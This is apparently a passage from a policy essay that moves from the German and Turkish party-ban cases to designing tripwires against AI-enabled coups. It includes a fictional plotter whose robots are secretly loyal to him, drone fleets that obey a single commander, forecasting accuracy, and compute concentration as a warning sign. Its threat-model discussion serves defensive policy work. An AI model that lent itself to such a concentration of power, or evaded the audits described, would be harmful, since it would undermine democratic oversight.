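The judges required an actively combative stance towards the constitutional order, but not any chance of success. The court later restated in its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* that it could ban a party even if, as far as anyone could judge, the party had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

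The German Communist Party (KPD) complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened cases for the European Court of Human Rights. The party lost in 1957. The Commission relied on the party's open declarations that it envisaged a dictatorship of the proletariat, under which people would lose the rights the party was claiming.

A rule like this rarely applies too late, and judges don't have to predict politics to use it. But it would let a state dissolve any tiny sect with a revolutionary programme. After the KPD ban, people who carried on the party's work could be prosecuted, although the court had never found that the party could have succeeded.

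### The National Democratic Party, 2017

The far-right National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) survived two attempts to ban it. The first began in 2001 and collapsed in 2003. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, attributes the collapse chiefly to the domestic intelligence services' informants in the party's upper ranks. If a state agent helps to write a party's speeches, a judge cannot tell how much of the extremism is the party's own. The Federal Constitutional Court now requires the state to withdraw its informants from a party's leadership before proceedings begin, and will not accept a case that rests mainly on material they helped to produce.

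The Bundesrat applied again in 2013 to have the NPD banned, and this time the judges reached a decision. They agreed with the Bundesrat that the party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, which would deprive everyone else of most of their rights. They also found that the party worked systematically towards this goal, but they unanimously refused to ban it.

The judges rejected the 1956 rule and added a requirement called potentiality. The state must now produce "specific and weighty indications" that the party could at least possibly succeed. Judges consider whether membership is rising or falling, and look at the party's money, organisation, election results, allies and public offices. Violence usually counts as strong evidence of potential. So does an "atmosphere of fear" that stops people from taking part freely in politics, even if it exists only in one region.

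The NPD did badly on nearly all of these. Its membership fell from 28,000 in 1969 to 5,048 at the end of 2013. It won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and had no seats in any state parliament, though it held 367 on local councils. According to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), other parties would not form coalitions with it, and the only place it had clearly succeeded in dominating was the tiny village of Jamel. The judges left other intimidation by its supporters to the police and the criminal courts.

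Potentiality is still a low bar. The Federal Constitutional Court explicitly refused to require that a takeover be probable, because the Basic Law's framers had watched the Nazis rise and wanted the state to step in early. A party can therefore fall within the rule long before it poses a concrete danger.

It is hard to say how this rule would have treated the Nazis in 1928. Their vote share was only twice the NPD's in 2013, but their membership was growing and their stormtroopers were fighting in the streets, so a ban would have been possible. However, the second NPD case took just over three years, and a case of that length started in the summer of 1928 would have ended in 1931, when the Nazis were already the second-largest party in parliament.

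The judges had also noted that the constitution gave them no option milder than a ban. Within months, parliament allowed the court to cut off state funding to parties that are hostile to the constitution, even if they have no chance of success. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from funding for six years.

### The Welfare Party, 2003

The Turkish case concerned a party that already held office. Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan, won about 10 per cent in the local elections of 1989, 22 per cent in the general election of 1995 and 35 per cent in the local elections of November 1996. Erbakan became prime minister in June 1996, in a coalition with a centre-right party. In May 1997, while he was still in office, the chief prosecutor at Turkey's highest appeal court applied to have Refah dissolved for undermining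 secularism. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998, confiscated its assets and barred Erbakan and other leading figures from party politics for five years.

Refah's official programme accepted secularism, so the prosecutor relied on what its politicians had said. Erbakan had proposed that citizens choose between several legal systems according to their beliefs, and in 1994 he had asked whether the change to a "just order" would be peaceful or violent. A Refah member of parliament had promised to fight to the end for Islamic law.

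In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Turkey's ban on the party. The judges held that a state does not have to wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out an undemocratic policy. They asked whether there was plausible evidence that the danger was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' words and acts could be attributed to the party as a whole, and whether these gave a clear picture of a party advocating an undemocratic society. The judges did not treat the party's official programme as decisive, because some parties had revealed their aims only after taking power.

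To decide whether the danger was imminent, the judges relied partly on an opinion poll from January 1997, which put Refah at 38 per cent and forecast 67 per cent at an election about four years later. They admitted that polls are uncertain, but thought the trend showed a real chance of Refah governing alone. Its moderate record in office did not reassure them, because a coalition partner had restrained it until then. They concluded that Turkey had acted after the danger had become real and before it was too late.

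All 17 judges of the court's Grand Chamber agreed on the outcome, but an earlier panel had split four to three, according to ICNL's summary of *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. In *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, the three dissenters, Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza (2001), considered the same speeches isolated remarks spread over about six years, many of them made before the government was formed. Some of the other evidence was weaker still, such as a decree that rearranged civil servants' working hours for Ramadan. Every minister had agreed to it, including those from the other party, and Turkish governments had issued similar decrees since 1981.

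The dissenters mainly argued that Refah had spent about a year in government without taking any step towards the society it supposedly wanted. They thought the state should have acted against individuals who broke the law, and noted that nobody had prosecuted the party's three leading figures for any of the acts in question.

The timing of the case matters a great deal for precommitment, because the Turkish court changed the conditions for a finding against a party too late for Refah to adapt. A statute had made such a finding depend on criminal convictions of the party's members. It also provided for the case to end if the party expelled an offending member within thirty days, and Refah had expelled one of the accused within a month. The court struck down the provision on convictions on 9 January 1998 and dissolved the party a week later.

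The ban did not end the movement. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been Refah's mayor of Istanbul, helped found a successor party in 2001. The party won the general election of November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber ruled. In 2008 the Turkish court came within one vote of dissolving that party too.

### The AfD in late 2026

Germany is now arguing about a major party, the Alternative for Germany (AfD), which won 43.8 per cent of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. MiGAZIN's *Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reported in October that the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, needed three votes from outside his party to become state premier. The vote is due on 8 December, and if he wins, he will be the first AfD politician to lead a German state.

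With support on that scale, potentiality should be easy to show. The harder legal question is whether the AfD as a whole seeks to abolish or undermine the democratic order. The federal domestic intelligence agency classified the entire party as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025, but in February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted the AfD's request for interim relief. According to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung, the main hearing begins on 10 March 2027, and many Christian Democrats would rather not discuss a ban until the court rules.

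Supporters of a ban think that time is running out. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported in August that at least 1,051 jurists had signed an open letter calling for immediate proceedings. The Social Democrats and Greens want a formal review, and in early December the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, called for a systematic one. Chancellor Friedrich Merz doubts that an application would succeed. In *Merz: banning the AfD will not solve the problem* (2026), he adds that a ban would do nothing about the problems that lead people to vote for the party. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

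So no one has applied for a ban. At their conference in early December, the federal and state interior ministers did not even put a proposed working group on the official agenda. Delay could make it harder for the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply, to do so. A state government led by Siegmund would control four of its 69 votes, too few to block an application, but every further state the AfD governs would make a majority harder to find.

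Meanwhile, politicians have taken smaller precautions that don't take away anyone's vote or dissolve a party. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the Bundestag has approved a bill to let the federal government limit intelligence cooperation with a particular state if there is factual evidence of serious harm to vital security interests. The interior ministers have also dropped their requirement that decisions be unanimous, so a single AfD minister could not block one.

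### Objections to acting early

A government that wants to get rid of its rivals can abuse the power to ban parties. Refah said, and no one disputed, that it was the fifteenth party Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved in recent times. Fuhrmann and colleagues note that prosecutors moved against the Turkish Communist and Socialist parties within two weeks of their founding. In Germany, too, the AfD's competitors control every institution that can apply for a ban.

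Defenders reply that these competitors can only apply for a ban. At least six of the eight judges on the German panel have to agree, and the court has rejected the only ban applications it has decided on their merits since the 1950s. This is a good answer as long as the judges are independent, but a government that has already packed the court, as Poland's did, could use a party-ban law against its opponents.

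Bans also restrict people because of what they might do later, which criminal law mostly avoids. The German judges tried to limit this by insisting that they ban organisations, never opinions, and that a party must have acted on its aims. The dissenters in the Refah case would have gone further and punished only individual offences. That would have been difficult in Turkey in 1997 because one of the accused, Şevket Kazan, was the minister of justice.

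A more general reply is that wrongly banning a party is a less serious mistake than failing to ban one that then abolishes democracy. Members of a banned party can start another, as Refah's did, while an abolished democracy may not get another chance. This argument has some merit, but without a limit it would justify banning almost anyone, since a sufficiently terrible outcome outweighs any small probability. In practice, potentiality sets that limit by requiring the state to show that the outcome could actually happen, though it leaves open how likely the outcome should have to be.

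Merz is probably right that a ban would not change voters' minds, but Loewenstein might have answered that it did not need to. A ban deprives a movement of its money, candidates and seats, and gives other parties time to win people back. The German parties used that time well in the 1950s, helped by very fast economic growth, but Turkey's secular parties did not.

### A plot without members or voters

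The table applies the German and Strasbourg courts' tests to Dr Reeves, the fictional project leader whose robots, secretly loyal to him, later surround the White House. It uses the public record just before the army deploys his systems, when it is still possible to stop him.

| Case | What the state must show | What the record on Reeves contains |
|---|---|---|
| KPD, 1956 | Hostile aims and a combative stance | No political programme and no hostile statements |
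| Refah, 2003 | A sufficiently imminent danger and a clear picture of an undemocratic society | A government contract and a successful security test |
| NPD, 2017 | Hostile aims, systematic action and a possibility of success | No members, voters or allied parties |

He passes all three. Popper's condition would not apply to him either, because he never refuses to argue and uses no force until the last day.

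Judges measure potentiality by membership, donations, votes and coalition partners, which all indicate how many people are willing to help. These are good indicators for a party, but a small group with AI might never need that help, so a court that waited for visible support could easily act too late.

Courts could also act too late because they are slow. The Turkish judges took about eight months to dissolve Refah, which was fast. Davidson thinks automated AI research might make years of progress in half that time.

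If the plotters already hold office in Germany, the government will not apply for a ban on its own party, although either chamber of parliament could still do so if the government did not control it. Turkey managed to act against a governing party because its chief prosecutor did not need the prime minister's permission. But Turkey's generals had also been pressing the prime minister, Erbakan, to give way since February 1997, and he resigned that June, months before the court ruled. This is an awkward precedent, since soldiers who push out an elected prime minister are themselves a threat to democracy. It also depended on an army that could defy the government, and an incumbent whose weapons obeyed only him would not face one.

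Some of the reasoning still applies. Both courts accepted that a state may act before anyone attempts a takeover, and every AI tripwire depends on that principle. The first NPD case shows the risk a government takes if it plants its own people inside an AI company and then relies on what they wrote there. The Refah case shows why legislators should settle the conditions for acting before anyone is under suspicion.

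For AI, the laws on militias and uniforms that Loewenstein surveyed are a better model than party bans. A constable enforcing the British law of 1936 could act against a man for wearing a political uniform, without proving that he planned to overthrow the state. A rule that no one may have sole command of most of a country's armed drones would work the same way. It would restrict an arrangement that is dangerous in anyone's hands, much as a bank requires two signatures on a large payment without accusing its staff of theft.

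Such a rule mostly avoids the objection that it punishes people for what they might do. It will often apply to officials who mean no harm, so its consequences must be ones an innocent person could reasonably accept. An official who loses sole command of the drones, for example, has to share a decision with a colleague but keeps the job, the vote and the right to complain about the change.

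## How certain must a warning be before anyone acts on it?

Wrongly taking sole command of a country's drones away from an official does much less harm than wrongly banning a political party, so it would be odd to demand the same certainty for both. A short calculation shows how far the two standards should differ.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let *p* be the probability that someone is really trying to seize power. Acting against a harmless person costs *C*, and failing to act against a real attempt costs *L*. Assume for now that the response always works, and that its cost doesn't matter if the threat was real. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is the better choice when

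*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

A government should sometimes act on a warning even when it thinks an attempt to seize power is unlikely. If missing a real attempt is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act on any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

The next step is to work out *p* from the evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of the officials who run military AI systems are plotting to seize power, and that auditors look for a sign shown by 90 per cent of plotters and 5 per cent of other officials. Among 10,000 officials, 90 of the 100 plotters show the sign, but so do 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so an official who shows the sign has about a 15 per cent chance of being a plotter.

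If *L* is 50, an inspection that costs 1 makes sense above a probability of 2 per cent, while shutting down the whole programme, which costs 20, makes sense only above 29 per cent. The auditors' evidence is strong enough to justify an inspection but not a shutdown. Arguing about whether a warning is credible is therefore not much use until people know what action it would lead to.

Responses also sometimes fail. If the response works with probability *r*, acting reduces the expected loss by only *rL*, and the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *rL*).

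| Chance that the response works | Inspect above | Shut down above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 29% |
| 50% | 4% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 80% |

In the bottom row, 15 per cent is no longer enough even for an inspection. Acting requires more certainty as the situation gets more desperate, because a response that rarely works mostly hurts innocent people. The thresholds rise further if the response does harm *C* even when the threat is real. A shutdown that always works would then need a probability of 40 per cent, and one that works a tenth of the time would never be justified.

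The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 per cent. If only one official in 1,000 were plotting, the same sign would imply a probability of 1.8 per cent, too low for either response. If one in 20 were, the probability would be 49 per cent, high enough to justify a shutdown. Two people who agree about the auditors' evidence can therefore disagree about what to do if they start with different estimates of how common plotters are.

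A government that could close any AI company on slight evidence could use that power to help it seize control itself. This is the problem with avoiding the argument above by making *L* enormous, on the grounds that a permanent dictatorship would be almost infinitely bad. With *L* at 10,000, a shutdown makes sense above 0.2 per cent. But if the government wrongly closed the last company able to resist a president, the false alarm might do as much harm as a miss. *C* would then equal *L*, and the threshold would be 50 per cent.

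### Leaving enough time to respond

A warning also has to come early enough to act on. People have to notice that an official has crossed the line, decide what to do, and then do it. The tripwire must come before the point of no return by at least the total time these three steps take.

Take the rule that no office may have sole command of more than half of a country's armed drones. Suppose one office gains 3 per cent of the fleet every month, and nobody could stop it once it had 80 per cent. It would take ten months to go from 50 to 80 per cent. Auditors who visit once a year could miss this whole period, but with quarterly visits they would notice the breach within three months. If a court then needed four months to rule and the army needed two to reassign command, the response would take at most nine months and finish at least a month before the office reached 80 per cent.

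If automated factories let the office gain 10 per cent of the fleet every month instead, the ten months would shrink to three. Lowering the limit would not help, because the office could gain 90 per cent of the fleet in the nine months the response takes. The only solution is a quicker response, such as automatically returning command to two people while the court considers the case. Few courts could rule in time otherwise, since even the Welfare Party case took about eight months.

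Moving a tripwire earlier usually makes it less reliable, because many harmless people take the first steps that a plotter would take. An office with 20 per cent of the drones, for example, is probably just large. Legislators who want an early tripwire should therefore attach a mild response to it.

### Keeping options open

A government can often wait and learn more, although the threshold rule assumes that it must choose once and for all. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that a developer wants to build on. The government can preserve the area now and still allow building later, but it can't restore the area once it has been built on. Arrow and Fisher showed that when better information may arrive, the government should count this loss of flexibility against development, even if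 it isn't averse to risk.

Permanently shutting down an AI company destroys options in the same way. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that its chief executive is planning a coup, and that, as before, a coup would do 50 units of harm and a mistaken shutdown 20. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 20 (40 per cent of 50), and a permanent shutdown has an expected harm of 12 (60 per cent of 20), so under the threshold rule the government should shut the company down. But suppose the government could instead pause the company's work for three months, which would do 2 units of harm, and investigators would find out the truth in that time. The government could then shut the company down only if the chief executive was guilty, and the total expected harm would be 2. Even if the investigators were wrong one time in five, the expected harm would be 8.4, still well below 12.

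This is a good argument against irreversible suppression, but people often use it to justify any kind of delay. The pause keeps losses low only if it stops the plot. If there were an even chance that the chief executive would pass the point of no return before the investigators reported, the expected loss from pausing would be 2 plus 10, the same as from an immediate shutdown. If the chance were higher, the government should shut the company down at once.

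A government should halt any change that is becoming irreversible while it investigates a warning. In the drone case, that means stopping further transfers of command. A committee of inquiry that lets the transfers continue may look cautious, but it gives up the most important option, which is to stop them while they can still be reversed.

### How well political warnings have worked

The 90 per cent and 5 per cent in the auditors' example are invented, and real political warnings have been less accurate. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a CIA-funded attempt to predict civil wars, genocides and collapses of democracy two years ahead. The researchers counted 141 outbreaks between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

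The study compared each outbreak of instability with three stable countries from the same region at the same time. Its model needed only four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The type of regime mattered most. The odds of an outbreak were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions as in full autocracies. The model correctly classified over 80 per cent of both outbreaks and stable cases.

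Goldstone and colleagues then applied the model to almost every country from 1995 to 2004, estimating its coefficients only from earlier years. They treated the riskiest fifth of country-years as warnings.

| | Outbreak two years later | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but only 7 per cent of its warnings were right, as one would expect when outbreaks are rare. The high rate of false alarms is easy to miss in the matched comparison, where 87 per cent of the cases in the riskiest tenth were followed by an outbreak. But a quarter of all the cases in that comparison were outbreaks, compared with fewer than one in 50 in the world at large.

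Some of the 233 false alarms were early warnings of outbreaks that came later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an outbreak within five years. Accuracy fell only to 75 per cent when they forecast four years ahead, so earlier warnings of slow-moving risks like these need not be much less accurate.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the model on other periods and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the same years Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it. It performed relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

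Coups are harder still to predict. In Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward describe a model tested on 2010 to 2019. It scored 0.81 on one standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. If you picked one country-year with a coup attempt and one without, the model would give the higher risk to the one with the attempt 81 per cent of the time. However, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues that this measure is generally inappropriate for rare events, because predicting quiet years counts as much as predicting the events themselves. It recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alarms are real. On that measure the coup model scored 0.047, which means roughly one alarm in 20 was real, compared with 0.012 for guessing at random.

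With the costs assumed earlier, warnings that are right 5 or 7 per cent of the time would easily justify an inspection, but they are far too unreliable to justify a shutdown.

Individual cases show a similar problem. A coup model described in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* ranked Turkey 26th out of 161 countries for the risk of a coup attempt in 2016, the year of the failed attempt there. Anyone relying on it would have had to watch 25 other countries at least as closely. Students at the London School of Economics built models from data on 150 countries, but report in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* that the models completely missed the assault on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students explain that the models measure conditions such as military influence in government, so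 the models can't detect crises that start with political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms.

Asking experts doesn't solve the problem, although asking enough of them helps. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, the political scientist Andrew Little and the monitoring group Bright Line Watch checked forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for American democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45 per cent, but only 22 per cent happened. Even when an individual expert was more than 90 per cent sure, the event happened just 61 per cent of the time.

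The median forecast was much better than the individual ones. Only one of the 40 events that the median expert rated below 50 per cent happened, while 13 of the 16 rated at 75 per cent or higher did. A government should therefore give little weight to one alarmed expert but quite a lot to a large panel that is nearly unanimous. But 69 events in one country is a small sample, and many were much easier to foresee than a coup.

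### Can anyone measure backsliding objectively?

A tripwire for democratic backsliding would need a measure that a government could not easily dismiss as its critics' opinion. The best-known measures, from the Gothenburg-based research project V-Dem and the American organisation Freedom House, depend heavily on experts' judgement. Both show a modest worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade.

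Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that require little judgement. They found that ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists were being killed for their work. Little and Meng suggest that the experts' ratings may differ from these facts because the experts have become more pessimistic, or because leaders have switched to methods that are harder to count. They think pessimism explains at least some of the difference.

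The main reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), comes from researchers who work on V-Dem. They argue that today's elected leaders mostly concentrate power gradually, by weakening courts, the press and civil society, and that election results are a poor guide to this. Their index fell clearly in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022 and rose clearly in only 11. Little and Meng respond in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that this doesn't explain why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened their opponents' rights.

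An experiment has since tested whether pessimism affects the scores. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts and asked half of them about democracy worldwide before asking about the country they knew best. This made no statistically significant difference to what they said about democracy in that country, though it unexpectedly made them more negative about its restaurants. The result is reassuring but not conclusive. About 88 per cent of the experts already thought that global democracy had declined, so asking them about it first may have had little effect, and the experiment could not show whether experts' standards had changed over the years.

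The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Little and Meng accept that backsliding has happened in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and nobody in the exchange disputes their finding about election results. But both kinds of measure have weaknesses as tripwires. A count of lost elections is hard to dispute, but it may not change until a leader has already disabled the courts. Expert scores may fall earlier, but the leader can say that the experts are biased, and answering him would take another study.

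It is much easier to count who can command a weapons system than to rate the health of a democracy. This is one advantage AI tripwires could have over every measure in this dispute.

### Why the past may mislead about AI

Statistical models need past cases to estimate how common an event is and what signs precede it, and there is no record of AI-enabled coups. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) notes that such models are poorly suited to rare events and to situations where the underlying context has changed in ways the data don't reflect.

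Historical figures may be a poor guide if AI changes how power is seized. In the LSE project, the strongest predictor of a coup by far was the influence of the armed forces in government. This makes sense if a coup needs soldiers' support, but it may be a poor predictor of a plot that relies on robots. The historical figures are also most reassuring about rich democracies, where the leading AI companies are. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated from historical data that the chance of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that had failed. That estimate reflects a world in which an American president needed many people's cooperation. If AI removed that need, the estimate would no longer be a safe starting point.

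Relying on past data could also lead people to overestimate the risk. Good Authority thought its forecasts for 2017 were probably too high because the model was trained mostly on years with more coup attempts. Anyone who estimates the risk of a coup in Canada from the historical rate in poor autocracies will overestimate it.

Auditors could count how many harmless officials and companies show a given warning sign, but nobody knows how many future plotters would show it, because nobody has observed any. Suppose 1 per cent of officials are plotters and 5 per cent of harmless officials show the sign. An official who shows it then has about a 15 per cent chance of being a plotter if the sign appears in 90 per cent of real attempts, and about a 6 per cent chance if it appears in only 30 per cent. Either probability justifies an inspection but not a shutdown, so the decision can be made without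 knowing precisely how plotters behave.

The false alarm rate matters more for drastic responses. With the same 1 per cent of plotters, 90 per cent of whom show the warning sign, the probability that an official who shows it is plotting reaches the 29 per cent needed for a shutdown only if no more than about 2 per cent of harmless officials show it too. Auditors could check whether a proposed tripwire meets that standard before a legislature adopts it.

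Plotters may also adapt. Coup models mostly use facts that nobody falsifies to hide a coup, such as infant mortality, but a plotter who has read the AI statute will know what the auditors are looking for. If half of the plotters who would have shown the sign learned to hide it, the probability that an alarm pointed to a real plot would fall from 15 to 8 per cent. More worryingly, the auditors would miss 55 per cent of plotters instead of 10 per cent, so a year without alarms would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

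### What makes a good tripwire

Good tripwires have to be visible to people outside the office or company they restrain. A recent experiment shows how hard this is. Bright Line Watch chose 39 events that would threaten American democracy, and the forecasting platform Metaculus (2025) asked the public to predict which would happen in 2025–26 and in 2027–28. Each question describes a specific, observable event.

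One Metaculus question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign within six months of active duty, or take a civilian post in the executive branch. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, met the conditions when she filed to run for Congress on 20 January 2026. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed, and forecasters on the platform still put the chance at 7 per cent when two AI forecasting systems pointed out in July that it had already happened. Metaculus had to cancel another question, about mergers approved after political donations, partly because the answer depended on information that was not public.

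A public record is necessary but not enough. Someone must have the job of checking it, and the tripwire's condition must not depend on facts that only the suspect knows. For example, sole command of a drone fleet meets this standard only if outside auditors have a right to inspect the command system and don't have to take the defence ministry's word for it.

Auditors also need to see the sign early, which is easier if they watch the direction of change as well as the level. The LSE students suggest comparing a country's risk with its own history. An office whose share of the drones has jumped from 5 to 30 per cent in a year deserves a closer look than one that has held 35 per cent for decades, even though neither has reached the limit.

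A warning sign should also be hard to evade. The best signs are things a plotter can't do without. A general planning a coup with drones can avoid incriminating emails, but at some point he has to be able to command the drones. A good sign is also hard to fake, because otherwise an ambitious minister could get rid of a rival by planting evidence. A forged memo might fool a court, but a test of who can actually command the drones would be much harder to rig.

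When people choose the warning signs also matters. A commenter on the Metaculus announcement described Bright Line Watch as a group of left-wing academics who had listed things they expected the current administration to do. Metaculus promised to reconsider the word "nonpartisan" and pointed out that the group had also harshly criticised the Biden administration. Whoever is right, the complaint was predictable, because the list appeared in December 2025, when people already knew who was president and four of the events had happened. A list agreed before an election with an unpredictable winner would be easier to defend.

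By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events the index was tracking for 2025–26 had happened. The index is a forecasting tournament, so Metaculus settled the questions and the forecasters' scores changed. A tripwire also needs a stated response, and the clearest model for this comes from AI safety. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. One example is a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction.

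Karnofsky has five criteria for choosing a tripwire capability. It should be part of a plausible threat, and that threat should carry at least some real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Reducing the risk should require difficult measures. The description of the capability should be precise enough to guide the design of tests, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

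Karnofsky argues that developers should take quick, cheap precautions as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, and so reserves tripwires for difficult measures. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. If auditors could cut the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.25, inspecting an official would make sense whenever the probability that the official was plotting exceeded 0.5 per cent. With 1 per cent of officials plotting, the auditors should then inspect everyone routinely, and legislators could save their tripwires for more burdensome measures.

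Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could feasibly run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passes, he thinks developers should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability. A similar test for a drone fleet might be an unannounced exercise in which the legislature's auditors order the drones to stand down against their commander's wishes. If the drones keep obeying the commander, the auditors don't need to debate how probable the danger is.

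Karnofsky deliberately leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability out of his criteria. That is reasonable when the question is which capabilities are dangerous, and a company that tests its own model may have no reason to hide the result from itself. But a chief executive who wants power has strong reasons to hide what the company's systems can do and whom they obey, and may be in charge of the people who run the tests. A tripwire for seizures of power therefore has to be designed from the start so that outsiders can check it, even if the signs they can see are less precise than those available only to insiders.

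## Are concentrated computing power and a wide capability lead usable warning signs?

A legislature that wants warning signs outsiders can check could start with what outsiders already measure. In The Cognitive Revolution's July 2025 interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the interviewer asked Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, what might show that such a coup was becoming more likely. Davidson said he had no amazing answer, but he gave a fairly long list of possible signs.

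He would watch the capability gaps among the leading AI companies and between those companies and open-source models. He would ask whether companies share their best systems with the public, or at least with several trusted institutions, such as political parties and different parts of government. He would also track AI companies' revenues, the automation of governments and armies, and the usual measures of press freedom, censorship and surveillance. He would also ask whether Congress or the courts can see how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities.

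Outsiders can check some of these signs much more easily than others.

| Sign | Who can check it today |
|---|---|
| Gap between rivals' released models | Anyone who can test them |
| Ownership of chips and data centres | Outside researchers, roughly |
| Gap between released and internal models | The companies, and any evaluators they let in |
| What the chips are doing, and for whom | The companies |
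| Use of AI to design weapons | The company or ministry concerned |
| Press freedom and surveillance | Researchers, who disagree about how to measure them |

Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent from existing political trends alone. He said that much of his worry came from expecting rapid progress in AI while nobody was regulating the companies and few people were restraining the president, rather than from the indicators.

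### Who owns the computing power

The computing power used to train and run AI systems is easy to watch because few companies make the chips and the data centres that house them are enormous. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

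Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In September 2026, Colossus 2 topped Epoch AI's ranking of the largest AI data centres, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and people nearby would notice a site that size being built or connected to the grid.

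Ownership of compute is therefore visible enough to monitor, and it usually changes slowly enough for a court or legislature to respond. But it is weak evidence of a seizure of power. Suppose a law required an investigation whenever three companies held more than half of the world's AI compute. That condition is already met, and it would stay met whether or not anyone was plotting. The three companies also rent much of their capacity to others, so their share doesn't show who is using the chips or for what purpose.

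Control of computing power can change without any chips moving. Stead and Hobbs point out that unequal access to AI may arise gradually, rapidly or instantly, for example if someone hacks a system or a government takes it over by force. If a president seized an AI company's data centres, each company's and country's share of the world's chips would look the same as it did the day before.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a measure that would show outsiders more about how an AI company uses its computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's illustrative example, 64 per cent of a company's computing power goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers, while most of the rest goes to safeguards and safety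 research or sits idle.

Larsen and Dean want these disclosures in order to slow AI development, but their logs would also record the user behind many of the jobs. If a chief executive began running a tenth of the company's chips through a private account, the published totals might not change, but an auditor could see it in the log. Like any check on what happens inside a company, the scheme depends on the company's honesty, and Larsen and Dean worry that a company might hide part of its compute.

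### Legal thresholds

Several governments have already used compute as a tripwire, imposing duties once the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a fixed threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set one at 10^26. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold.

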